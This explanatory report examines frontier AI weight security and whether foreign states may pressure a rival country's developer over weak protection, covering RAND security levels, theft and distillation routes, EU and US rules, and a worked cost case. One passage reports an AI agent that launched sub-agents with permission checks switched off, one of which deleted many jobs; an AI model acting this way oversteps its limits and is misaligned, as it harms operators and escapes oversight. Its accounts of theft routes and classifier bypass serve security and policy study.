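# Weak Security at a Rival's AI Developer as Grounds for Foreign Demands or Coercion

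## How well are the most capable AI models protected against theft?

Weight security means protecting the files that make up a trained AI model from unauthorized copying. For most of the short history of AI companies, it was a commercial concern, since a stolen model costs its developer money. It is now also an issue between states, because the most capable models can find and exploit software flaws, and some may help with biological weapons. Someone who steals a model in California can use it against people in Warsaw or Nairobi, whose governments had no say in how the company protected it.

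Whether a government may complain, make demands or apply pressure over a foreign developer's poor security, as it would over a badly guarded store of dangerous material, depends first on how good that security is. On present evidence, OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, can probably keep out most criminals but probably not a determined intelligence agency. Anthropic concedes that it probably could not keep out such an agency.

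### What a thief gets, and what a thief still needs

A model such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights. During training, a computer adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model answers well, so the weights hold what the model has learned. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes an enormous amount of computing power and money, but copying the finished file takes hardly any of either.

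Anyone who has a model's weights can run it without most of the developer's safeguards. Some safeguards are trained into the model, such as refusing to help with a weapon, but a person with the weights can often train them away. Other safeguards are separate from the weights. Developers run programs called classifiers that block dangerous requests. They also keep logs, check who their customers are and close accounts.

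Some of the safeguards on Anthropic's models are separate from the weights. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's reading of the company's disclosures, reports that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights. Fable 5 is on general release and has wider classifier coverage, while Mythos 5 is open only to invited organisations because of its hacking ability. A thief who took the weights of the public model would therefore have the restricted one too. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), an Israeli news report, adds that the thief would be free of company oversight. Anthropic also could not switch off the stolen copy.

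A thief still needs computing power to run a stolen model. Developers rarely publish the size of their best models, so this example uses a hypothetical one with a trillion weights at one byte each. The file is one terabyte and fits on a disk from an ordinary shop. To run the model at a useful speed, the thief has to hold all of it in the fast memory of AI chips. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has about 1.1 terabytes of that memory, so one or two servers would be enough for a handful of users. A mid-sized company or a well-funded criminal group could afford that. Running thousands of copies at once takes a data centre, so far fewer thieves could plausibly do it.

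To run a stolen model, a thief must know its internal layout, or steal that as well, and then adapt software to run it. This takes skill, but plenty of engineers already do this kind of work with models whose developers publish the weights. Having the file does not give the thief the knowledge to train the next model, though, and the stolen model becomes outdated as fast as the field advances.

### Distillation, unauthorised access and open release

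News stories about "stolen AI" often concern something other than the theft of a model's weights, most commonly distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one. Anthropic defines a "distillation attack" as the "unauthorized, systematic extraction of a model's output transcripts" by someone who gets around its controls in order to train a separate model. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the definition in full. Anthropic counts an attack as successful if it gathers roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and they make the new model measurably better at coding, hacking or biology.

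Anthropic uses a smaller model to rewrite parts of Claude's visible reasoning as shorter paraphrases, so that a copier has less to learn from. When Anthropic trained models on these transcripts to test the defence, the paraphrasing clearly reduced their gains in coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. The company calls its defences "not yet highly robust". The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic has accused several Chinese developers, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of copying its models. Governments have taken up such complaints.

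Distillation transfers only some of a model's abilities, and the copier must be able to query the model. Stealing the weights transfers all of its abilities and doesn't require query access. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had a system called Model 2, somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, which it keeps for internal use. Outsiders can't distill Model 2 because they can't query it, but a thief who got inside Anthropic's network might be able to steal its weights.

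In unauthorised access, an intruder gets hold of a password or digital key and uses the model on the developer's own machines. The intruder can use the model to do harm or to collect transcripts for distillation, but the developer can end the access by cancelling the password or key.

When a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, there is nothing left to steal. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* rates the freely available Chinese model GLM 5.3 as equal in capability to Mythos 5. If that is right, a thief would gain little by taking Mythos 5. By contrast, thezvi thinks Model 2 is probably the best model in the world and that its theft would be extremely bad. The two judgements are compatible because the damage from a theft depends on how far the stolen model is ahead of what anyone can download. The models furthest ahead are the ones developers have not released.

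### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for measuring how well developers protect their models from theft has five security levels, SL1 to SL5. RAND, an American non-profit research organisation with long ties to US national security work, published it in 2024. Each level corresponds to the kind of attacker that a developer at that level could probably stop from stealing its model weights.

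| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy opening | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading hacking organisations, including many state agencies | A hundred specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
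| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

The scale's levels cover physical as well as digital attacks, so a developer with strong software security but a poorly guarded data centre would score badly. The scale has no legal force of its own.

The difference between SL4 and SL5 is easy to overlook because both concern attacks by states. SL4 covers the routine operations of a strong intelligence service, for which the company is one target among many. SL5 covers what the strongest services can do when their government badly wants one particular thing and will fund the effort for years. People who say that a company "cannot stop China" may mean either, and the remedies differ greatly in cost. Specialists disagree about whether any company could reach SL5, or should try.

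### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported, based on security reviews and two people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI and Anthropic are both at or just below level 3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, who used to work at the National Security Council in the White House and has studied how the two companies protect themselves, told the paper that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3" and that this is well below what a company needs to defend against a state like China.

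Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser who earlier led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, thinks the companies spend too little on security given the dangers they describe. She said the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more" (quoted in Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

The difference between "at level 3" and "just below level 3" deserves little confidence. The two people are anonymous, and Reuters said it could not verify the story independently. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems, which is a fair complaint because an outside reviewer can miss a security hole as easily as an unpublicized control. The larger claim, that neither company could reliably stop a capable state, is better supported because Anthropic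 had already said nearly the same thing.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, states that the company protects its model weights to its own standard, ASL-3 (for "AI Safety Level"). The standard covers criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that chain together "zero-days", which are flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. According to the report, no frontier developer, including Anthropic, can currently stop such attackers, and Anthropic is investing heavily in being able to do so.

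Anthropic's ASL-3 standard is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3, but the two do not quite match. SL3 is meant to stop insiders, while ASL-3 does not cover sophisticated insiders. This difference may be part of what Rosen means by "not even fully", though that is a guess.

The case about OpenAI is weaker because it rests on the newspaper's sources, Rosen's study, and a competitor's statement about the whole industry. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the security of AI companies, also puts the frontier companies at roughly level 3, but this estimate is much weaker evidence than an inspection would be.

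Anthropic lists ten controls on its weights. For example, two people must approve any access, staff log in with physical security keys, and only programs on an approved list may run. Another control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. At one megabyte a second, the hypothetical one-terabyte model from earlier would take more than eleven days to copy out, which gives defenders time to notice. Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten controls but blacked out the caveats and did not show which six they apply to. This is a sensible precaution against thieves, but it also means that a foreign government reading the report cannot tell how good the controls are.

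Anthropic expects protecting its model weights to get harder. New computing capacity keeps coming online at outside providers, whose security varies. AI is also improving faster than defences, which helps attackers. And whenever Anthropic closes another route to its models, through stricter customer checks or better protection against distillation, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison. Pressing for better defences against distillation alone could therefore increase the incentive to steal the weights.

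Rosen told the Financial Times that, to protect their models better, the companies would have to cut systems off from outside networks, tighten control over their suppliers and give fewer employees access to sensitive material, all of which could slow the development of new models. She also wants the US government to share classified threat assessments and specialist expertise with them. Anthropic plans what it calls "moonshot" research into security against the best-resourced attackers, and ties the plan to the point at which AI has greatly sped up AI research. Commentators have reacted differently to its openness about the limits of its security. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* credits the company with naming state theft as out of scope "rather than papering over it", while thezvi welcomes the disclosures in general but calls this one "no good".

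### The incident record

By December 2025 no developer or government had publicly confirmed a theft of weights from a frontier developer's systems, and the 2026 incidents described here were of other kinds. Earlier, in 2023, Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum. No one had to break into Meta to get them, so the leak is weak evidence of how well a company can guard weights it doesn't share.

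In 2023, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole private information about the company's technology. Such information can help a rival build a model, but it doesn't include the model itself.

The most serious recent case that Anthropic has described dates from April 2026. A few contractors at firms that label data for the company exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain a digital key, which they used to run models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the route stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it gave access to Mythos Preview without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip, contained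 it within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. The contractors did not take model weights or customer data, or breach the company's core networks.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* gives a somewhat different account of what may be the same incident, in which an unauthorised group reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day of its limited release. Both accounts describe use of a running model, which is why Anthropic could stop it in an hour and a half. Anthropic could not have cut off access if the contractors had taken the weights. thezvi thinks distillation was a far likelier danger than a weapon.

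In September 2026, three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) reports that they were working within a bug-hunting programme. Three people are a much smaller team than the ten-strong syndicate that level 3 should stop. But RAND's levels concern the model weights, which are normally protected by further controls, so a break-in at the company does not by itself disprove the rating.

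The lack of a confirmed theft offers only limited reassurance, because a spy agency that had copied a frontier model would keep quiet about it and the developer might not know. Anthropic needed a tip to discover the April access. In another episode from the August report, an employee whose AI use the company did not log set an AI agent to work on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started further agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of those deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic discovered the episode because of the deletion. The company admits that its after-the-fact monitoring still does not cover every employee or all use of such machines. These episodes suggest that a careful thief could go unnoticed for some time, though they are not evidence that anyone has stolen weights.

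### Chinese developers

None of this evidence comes from inside a Chinese developer. The Financial Times story rates two American companies. Anthropic's claim that no frontier developer can stop the strongest attackers would cover DeepSeek and Moonshot, but Anthropic is an outsider and a competitor to both. One concrete finding dates from January 2025, when the security firm Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the internet, with chat records and access keys inside. The lapse was embarrassing, but it is weak evidence of how DeepSeek guards weights, since the company was giving away the weights of its main models at the time.

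A good part of the Chinese industry publishes its model weights. Those developers need to guard only the models they hold back or have yet to release, and outsiders can do little more than guess how well they do so. One exposed database is not enough evidence for an American official to claim that Chinese developers are less secure than American ones, or for a Chinese official to claim the reverse.

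## Why might one state see another's weak AI security as a threat to itself?

A government that worries about a foreign developer's security is worried about an externality, the economist's word for a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision behind it. A factory that saves money by dumping waste upstream of a town is the usual example. An AI developer saves money on guards, software controls and staff vetting, and some of the people downstream live in other countries. The argument runs like this:

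1. The developer's model could do serious harm in the wrong hands.
2. Weak security makes it likely that criminals, terrorists or a hostile state will steal the model.
3. Much of the harm would cross borders.
4. The developer and its host state would bear only part of the harm, so they spend too little on preventing it.
5. Other states therefore have a legitimate interest in the developer's security.

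A "legitimate interest" means only that the host state cannot dismiss a complaint as none of the other state's business. It does not settle whether international law obliges the host to do anything. The weakest part of the argument is the claim about theft, because the people most able to steal a frontier model are probably not those most likely to cause mass harm with it.

### What a stolen model could do

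The clearest recent evidence of danger concerns codebreaking. Faisal reports that on 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. Four days later, *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) relayed an Axios story on what the companies had told the agency. Axios also reports that the US administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. If it did so because the models were dangerous, it would have difficulty persuading other governments that a stolen copy would be harmless.

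The companies said they would need more computing power to break encryption, so a thief with a couple of servers could not do it. A thief might also prefer to steal the discovery itself, which could be stored in an ordinary document, rather than the weights.

Ordinary hacking takes less computing power. In August 2026, more than 100 people signed an open letter warning that AI-enabled attacks could soon put hospitals and companies at risk (CBS News, *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*). It is less certain whether such models help attackers more than defenders. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testified to a US congressional commission in April that attackers were mostly experimenting, while defenders had more reports of flaws than they could handle. Still, the first premise requires only a serious possibility of harm, which the evidence supports.

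### Who would steal a model, and why

OpenAI and Anthropic can probably keep out most criminals already, so the most likely thief is an intelligence agency. This weakens the argument, because an engineered disease could reach the thieving state's own cities, and that state has much to lose if others trace an attack back to it.

*Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post that Banerjee calls hastily written, lists possible motives for theft. A thief could remove the model's safeguards and use it for surveillance or weapons work. It could also sell a copy to another government, perhaps for $100 million or more, or use an unreleased model to speed up its own AI research. Selling access to the public makes less sense, because a country like Russia lacks the chips to compete with OpenAI on price. An activist might publish the weights out of conviction, but Banerjee thinks a state probably wouldn't,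 because admitting the theft would harm it diplomatically.

Lohn thinks China's motives for stealing from AI developers were limited until recently but are now growing. A foreign government that wants to know what an unreleased model can do may have to steal it. The developers also hold records of thousands of newly found software flaws, which makes them attractive targets even for a spy with no interest in model weights.

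A model could still reach terrorists through a state. The agency that stole it might guard its copy less well than the developer had, sell it, or employ someone who leaks it. An insider at the developer could also give the model directly to terrorists. Each of these routes is plausible, but those with more steps can fail at more points. So the second premise holds fairly well for theft by states, but much less well for theft that ends in a terrorist attack.

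### Harm in other countries

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international panel of experts, points out that AI can do harm outside the country where its developer trained it. The report adds that anyone who stole the AI would not face the reputational, legal and commercial constraints that encourage developers to be careful.

How much harm crosses a border depends on what the thief does. An engineered disease would spread widely, while an attack on one country's power grid would mostly hurt that country, and a rival government might not mind. A state's own defences matter too. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) examines Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to a restricted model to find flaws in their software. The terms excluded Chinese and Russian firms, and compared with them, the large American firms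 with access roughly doubled the number of hidden flaws they removed.

If someone stole a model of that kind, Chinese and Russian software would have more unpatched vulnerabilities for the thief to exploit. The governments that Washington trusts least may therefore have some of the stronger grounds for complaint, since their countries face the risk from a theft without getting the protection.

### Why developers spend too little

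*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) predicted that AI companies would under-invest in preventing harm to people who are not their customers. An unhappy customer can leave or sue, but if an attacker uses a stolen model to break into a hospital in another country and the hospital loses its records, the people affected have no contract with the developer and may never learn which model the attacker used.

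Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, puts the same idea into a formula. A developer chooses the policy that maximizes π − χJ, where π is its profit, J is the total harm over time, with later harm counting for less, and χ is the share of the harm that the developer bears. If χ is 0.05, a precaution that prevents $100 of harm is worth $5 to the developer, so the developer will reject it if it costs $6. Commey applies the formula to the decision whether to publish a model, but it fits spending on security just as well.

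Developers do have their own reasons to prevent theft. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that theft could imperil a developer's business and erase years of a country's technological lead. The host state's fear of losing that lead is probably the strongest pressure against under-spending on security. Even so, the two American developers are still at about level 3. And if Banerjee is right that a thief could not profitably sell access, a developer would lose fewer customers to theft than one might expect.

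Competition makes the problem worse because a company that pays for strong security may fall behind competitors that don't. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's safety framework, which recommends security level 4 for a model that could automate AI research but says "the frontier AI field as a whole" must adopt it. For a less capable model, the framework cites "substantial innovation costs" as a reason against the higher levels.

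Better security at one company can also send thieves to another. *Internalization of Externalities in Interdependent Security* (2017) summarises research finding that people buy too little security when it also protects others, and too much when it pushes attackers towards others. Securing model weights probably has both effects. The Glasswing study found a similar shift among outside researchers who hunt for flaws. They reported about half as many in the code of firms with access to the model, and moved on to code that the model had not reached. A government that presses a single foreign developer may only change which developer gets robbed, so its interest is in the security of every developer with a comparable model.

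### The interest that rivals share

The best-known case for treating model weights as a proliferation problem is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief. They argue that great powers can deter one another but cannot count on deterring terrorists or small rogue states, whose behaviour is harder to predict. The powers should therefore keep dangerous capabilities away from both, as they have with nuclear material.

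Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments track advanced AI chips and stop smuggling, that developers protect weights and research secrets, and that public AI services block dangerous requests and check who their customers are. Rival powers could support this plan without goodwill toward each other. The United States, for example, wants Russia to keep track of its nuclear material because Americans would suffer too if a terrorist got hold of it. Hendrycks and colleagues apply this reasoning to Chinese AI chips, and it extends easily to weights.

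American and Chinese scholars have made similar arguments. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a set of essays from a US-Chinese dialogue, Kyle Chan warns of "safety arbitrage", in which malicious groups look for the least restricted AI system in either country. Qi Haotian, from the Chinese delegation, agrees that preventing such misuse is a shared security interest rather than a concession to a rival.

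Hendrycks and colleagues want security strong enough to stop well-resourced terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders, but they reject the goal of stopping the most capable states, a limit that matters a good deal to a state complaining about a rival's security. They say that goal could take years of extreme effort and drive away foreign talent, and that Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies. They also think publishing weights that could help with weapons of mass destruction may be far worse than losing them to a rival superpower, because anyone could then download them.

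RAND's level 3 is roughly this standard, since it covers criminal syndicates and insiders. On this argument, other states have good reason to insist that a developer actually reaches level 3, but much less reason to demand level 5, unless a state that stole the weights would be likely to let them spread.

### A worked case: states A and B and developer L

Suppose state A hosts a developer, L, whose weight security is at level 3, and state B complains. All the figures here are invented. The chance that someone steals L's model is 5% a year. A theft has a 10% chance of leading to a disaster that costs the world $200 billion, and B would bear 20% of that cost.

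B's expected loss is $200 million a year (5% × 10% × $200 billion × 20%). If L cut the risk of theft to 1% a year, this would fall to $40 million, saving B $160 million a year. To see why L and A might not act by themselves, suppose also that L would bear 5% of the cost, the rest of A 30%, and other countries the remaining 45%.

| Who bears the cost | Share | Expected yearly loss at 5% theft risk | At 1% theft risk | Saving |
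|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 5% | $50 million | $10 million | $40 million |
| The rest of A | 30% | $300 million | $60 million | $240 million |
| B | 20% | $200 million | $40 million | $160 million |
| Other countries | 45% | $450 million | $90 million | $360 million |
| Total | 100% | $1 billion | $200 million | $800 million |

If the better security costs $300 million a year, its benefits to the world exceed its cost, but L would save only $40 million, and L and A together only $280 million. B could close the $20 million gap by threatening A, but its interest in L's security can also be a reason to contribute the $20 million a year itself, since it would still come out $140 million ahead.

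The result depends heavily on the size of the disaster, which nobody can measure, so two governments could agree on every premise and still disagree about how much those premises matter. If the disaster cost $200 billion, B's saving would be modest for a large government and a poor reason to risk a serious quarrel. If it were a pandemic costing $10 trillion, B would save $8 billion a year.

Suppose another developer publishes an open-weight model as capable as L's six months after L finishes its own. From then on, stealing L's model gives a thief nothing they couldn't get by downloading the open one. B's saving therefore stops after six months, so it falls from $160 million to $80 million in the first year and is zero after that.

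Even $80 million may overstate the saving. A thief needs time to prepare, so the danger from a stolen copy might build up evenly over two years. Someone who steals the model during those first six months has it for an average of three months before everybody else does. That is an eighth of two years, so the saving would fall to $10 million. B is no safer, because the danger now comes from the open model, which L's security can't affect.

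Commey's model covers the more general case, in which an adversary may find a substitute at any time. A determined adversary can steal a model, distil one, buy access through a middleman or wait for a foreign release, and λ is the sum of the rates for these routes. The chance that the adversary still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). For sophisticated adversaries, Commey assumes a starting value of 0.95 a year, which is not based on measurement. At that rate, they have a 38% chance of obtaining an equivalent model within six months and a 61% chance within a year.

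If theft contributes 0.05 of that 0.95, cutting it to 0.01 lengthens the adversary's expected wait by roughly 17 days, from about 1.05 years to 1.10. The delay would be much longer for an unreleased model well ahead of its rivals, because outsiders cannot query it and no substitute exists, so theft may be almost the only route. Small-time criminals also have few substitutes, so keeping a model from them delays them for much longer.

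A short delay can still be valuable if defenders use it. Under a programme like Glasswing, defenders need time to repair their software before an attacker obtains a similar model and before the public release. A theft in the first month would take that time away. B's case for better security at L is therefore strongest while L's model is ahead of all others and B's software still has the flaws that the model can find.

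### When the complaining state is also a thief

A may answer that B's own spies are the main reason L has a security problem, and real accusations lend that answer some support. In September 2026 US agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of extracting abilities from American models on an industrial scale, possibly with the Chinese government's knowledge, according to IBTimes UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms* (2026). The accusation concerned distillation, not the theft of weights, but an American official would cite it if Beijing complained about lax security at Anthropic.

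The accusation weakens B's complaint but doesn't defeat it. Suppose B's spies account for three of the five percentage points of yearly theft risk. B can remove those three points by calling off its spies, so it can fairly complain only about the other two, which cost it $80 million a year rather than $200 million. That remaining risk still threatens B, however badly B behaves. A state can also try to steal a model for itself and still fear its spread to others, just as nuclear powers that spied on one another wanted to keep the bomb from everyone else.

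*Superintelligence Strategy* makes this mixture of motives explicit. It predicts that rivals will restrain one another by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects, a condition it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), and it lists weight theft among the covert steps a state might take. A government that followed the paper's advice would want L's model to be safe from terrorists but still accessible to its own agents.

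B's demands give some clue to its intentions. A demand that L reach level 4 or 5 suggests that B is sincere, because meeting it would make B's own spying harder. If B demands to inspect L's defences in detail, A has good reason to refuse, because B could use the inspection to prepare a theft.

### When the complaining state allows open release

B's complaint also looks odd if B lets its own developers publish the weights of comparable models. Suppose, again with invented figures, that M, a developer in B, removes cyberattack material from its training data to limit misuse, which lowers its model's score on a hacking test from 90% to 80%. M then publishes the weights.

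Anyone can then download a model that scores 80%. If L's model is no more dangerous than that, B's complaint about L's security makes little sense. Real governments could face the same problem, because Washington and Beijing both favour open models, as Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper point out in The Wire China. Governments also have no common rule to appeal to. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) observes that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

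B can avoid the inconsistency by complaining only about models that are clearly more dangerous than anything available for download. Such a complaint is based on marginal risk, the harm that a model adds to what people could already do. The gap may be small, since Lohn puts Chinese models about half a year behind the American leaders, but the newest model can still matter a great deal during that half-year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a series of releases, each adding only a little risk, can together add a large one. A state that keeps approving such releases has fewer and fewer foreign models it can complain about without being inconsistent.

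M's precaution gives B a better reply, though only a partial one. B could say that its developers remove dangerous material before publishing, while L leaves it in and guards the result badly. The same report says that filtering training data can be ten times as effective against later tampering as safeguards added after training. But M's filtering lowered the score by only ten points and left most of the hacking ability in place. B's position would also be more convincing if its law required the filtering rather than leaving it to each developer.

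### When security is a pretext

Finally, B may care more about slowing L down than about theft. Loke and Casper, who argue in The Wire China for US-Chinese cooperation on open models, warn that distrust could tempt governments to "weaponize safety standards". Qi similarly worries in the Brookings essays that rules built around restriction or containment could hold back legitimate innovation and widen the technology gap between countries.

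The suspicion is hard to dispel because the tighter controls that Rosen recommends could slow a developer down. In the worked case, suppose a few months' delay at L would be worth $2 billion to B's developers. B would then gain over twelve times as much from the delay as from a year of lower theft risk, so A would have reason to wonder which of the two B wanted.

Even if B has a bad motive, its complaint may still be true, because the motive doesn't change how easy L's weights are to steal. A can judge the demand by asking whether B holds its own developers to the same standard, whether B would accept a cheaper fix that protected the weights equally well, and what level of security B demands. Insisting that L actually stop criminals and insiders fits a fear of terrorism, while insisting on level 5 immediately, when L would need years to reach it, looks much more like an attempt to stop L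 from working.

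## Have governments already made demands about foreign developers' security?

Yes, EU law requires any company that sells one of the most capable AI models in the EU to protect it against theft, wherever the company is based. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that don't. The United States has also set security conditions, mostly for foreign companies that want to buy American chips.

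Several better-known disputes of 2026 concern something other than security, though they look like arguments about it. A government may object that a developer guards its model badly (weak custody), that the model is too powerful (dangerous capability), that someone has imitated it (copying) or that the government's own people cannot use it (denied access). The remedies can conflict, since locking a model away more tightly satisfies a complaint about custody but may provoke one about access.

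| Act | Date | Complaint | Instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | Weak custody | Market rule |
| US diffusion rule | January to May 2025 | Weak custody of American technology abroad | Export condition |
| US approval of chip sales to Gulf companies | November 2025 | Weak custody of American technology abroad | Export condition |
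| US diplomatic cable on distillation | April 2026 | Copying | Statement |
| US controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 to 30 June 2026 | Dangerous capability | Export condition |
| European lawmakers' "kill switch" remarks | Mid-2026 | Denied access | Statement |
| US advisory on distillation | September 2026 | Copying | Statement |
| Chen Yixin's article | September 2026 | Dangerous capability, denied access | Statement |
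| China's warning of "countermeasures" | September 2026 | American limits on Chinese models | Threat |

### The European duty to protect weights

The EU AI Act's *Article 55* applies to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to do large-scale harm to health, safety or society. Paragraph 1(d) requires the provider to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

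The article does not define "adequate", but *Recital 115* of the EU AI Act gives some idea of what the drafters meant. It lists accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and model theft among the dangers, and mentions securing the weights as one form of protection. The recital is an explanatory passage that helps courts interpret the law but creates no duties.

The European Commission's 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) contains the details. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to satisfy the Commission in some other way. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories.

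Signatories to the European Commission's code promise in Commitment 6 to provide enough protection to keep the risks from theft and unauthorised access "acceptable". According to *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers*, by the security professionals' association ASIS International, a developer must, among other things, keep a register of every device and location that holds the weights, prevent copying to devices it does not manage, and inspect its sites for intruders and unauthorised equipment. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) also lists protection against insiders.

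How strict these requirements are depends on each developer's "Security Goal", which names the attackers it means to stop. A developer that names criminals and ordinary insiders is aiming at something like RAND's level 3, while one that names the strongest intelligence agencies is aiming at level 5. Anthropic's standard leaves out sophisticated insiders and the most capable states. The Commission could tell Anthropic that this is too modest, but it would have to explain why the remaining risk is unacceptable, and specialists disagree about whether it is.

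The code also follows the logic of marginal risk by exempting from Commitment 6 any model less capable than one that anybody can download. Anthropic must still protect Mythos 5 if the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.3 merely equals it, but the commitment would lapse for Mythos 5 if a Chinese developer published a better open-weight model. According to the European Commission's text, the commitment also ends when a developer publishes a model's weights or securely deletes them. A company could therefore escape this duty by publishing the weights, though it would still have to assess and reduce other risks.

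### What the Commission would learn, and what it could do

A signatory must report a theft of weights to the Commission's AI Office within five days of learning of it or having good reason to suspect it. The initial report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the company's response. The root-cause analysis can come later, with updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Commission might therefore hear of a theft in California within a week and could warn the Polish government, but Kenya's government has no such channel. The deadline would not help anyone if the developer never noticed the theft.

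Signatories must also give the AI Office their unredacted reports on each model, so the Commission could learn more than other foreign governments can from the public versions. But signatories may still make redactions that national security law requires. If the US government classified the details of how a developer guards its weights, the Commission might not see them.

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone under them until 2 August 2026 (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). The Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to models and order a company to reduce a risk (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). *Article 101* of the EU AI Act caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover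 of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

The Commission must show that the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently, so a theft alone does not prove a violation. A developer that took adequate precautions and still lost its weights to a spy agency would have a defence.

A fine of this size might not change a developer's behaviour. In the invented case of developer L, better security left L $260 million a year worse off. If the largest possible fine were $600 million, the threat would change L's decision only if L thought the chance of paying the full amount was above 43% a year. That would be a high chance, given that the regulator has to prove negligence. The Commission's power to order a model off the EU market may worry developers more.

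The rule is ordinary market regulation in the sense that the Commission asks nothing of the American government and a developer that dislikes the rule can stay out of Europe. But it also affects security in the United States, because a model's weights are the same file everywhere. Guarding the copy in a Dublin data centre does not protect the model if a thief can take the copy in Virginia, so a developer that complies has to protect both. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the code may also shape what other countries expect of developers.

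Whether the rule covers unreleased models is less certain. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. The code calls for protecting unreleased models, but a company could dispute whether the Act covers an internal system like Anthropic's Model 2. The EU's demand may therefore have the least legal force for the models whose theft would do the most damage.

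### American conditions on chips and weights

An exporter can make good security a condition of sale. The AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have done this on a large scale. Foreign data-centre operators that wanted easier access to chips would have had to meet American standards for cybersecurity, physical security and staff vetting. The rule also extended export controls to the weights of advanced models and capped chip sales by country.

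The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, saying that it had "stifled American innovation", according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) instead describes a policy of not enforcing the rule, but on either account the planned control on weights was never enforced.

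The US government then negotiated conditions with each buyer separately. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved chip sales to two companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if it met security and reporting requirements.

These conditions cover American technology in foreign hands. They do not apply to a model that a foreign developer trained on chips it already owned or bought elsewhere. That case is harder for a complaining state because it has nothing to withhold. Still, by imposing the conditions, Washington has committed itself to the view that a government may take an interest in how foreign companies guard dangerous technology. An American official who dismissed Brussels's or Beijing's concerns about an American developer's security as interference would have to explain how they differ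 from Washington's own demands.

### The controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

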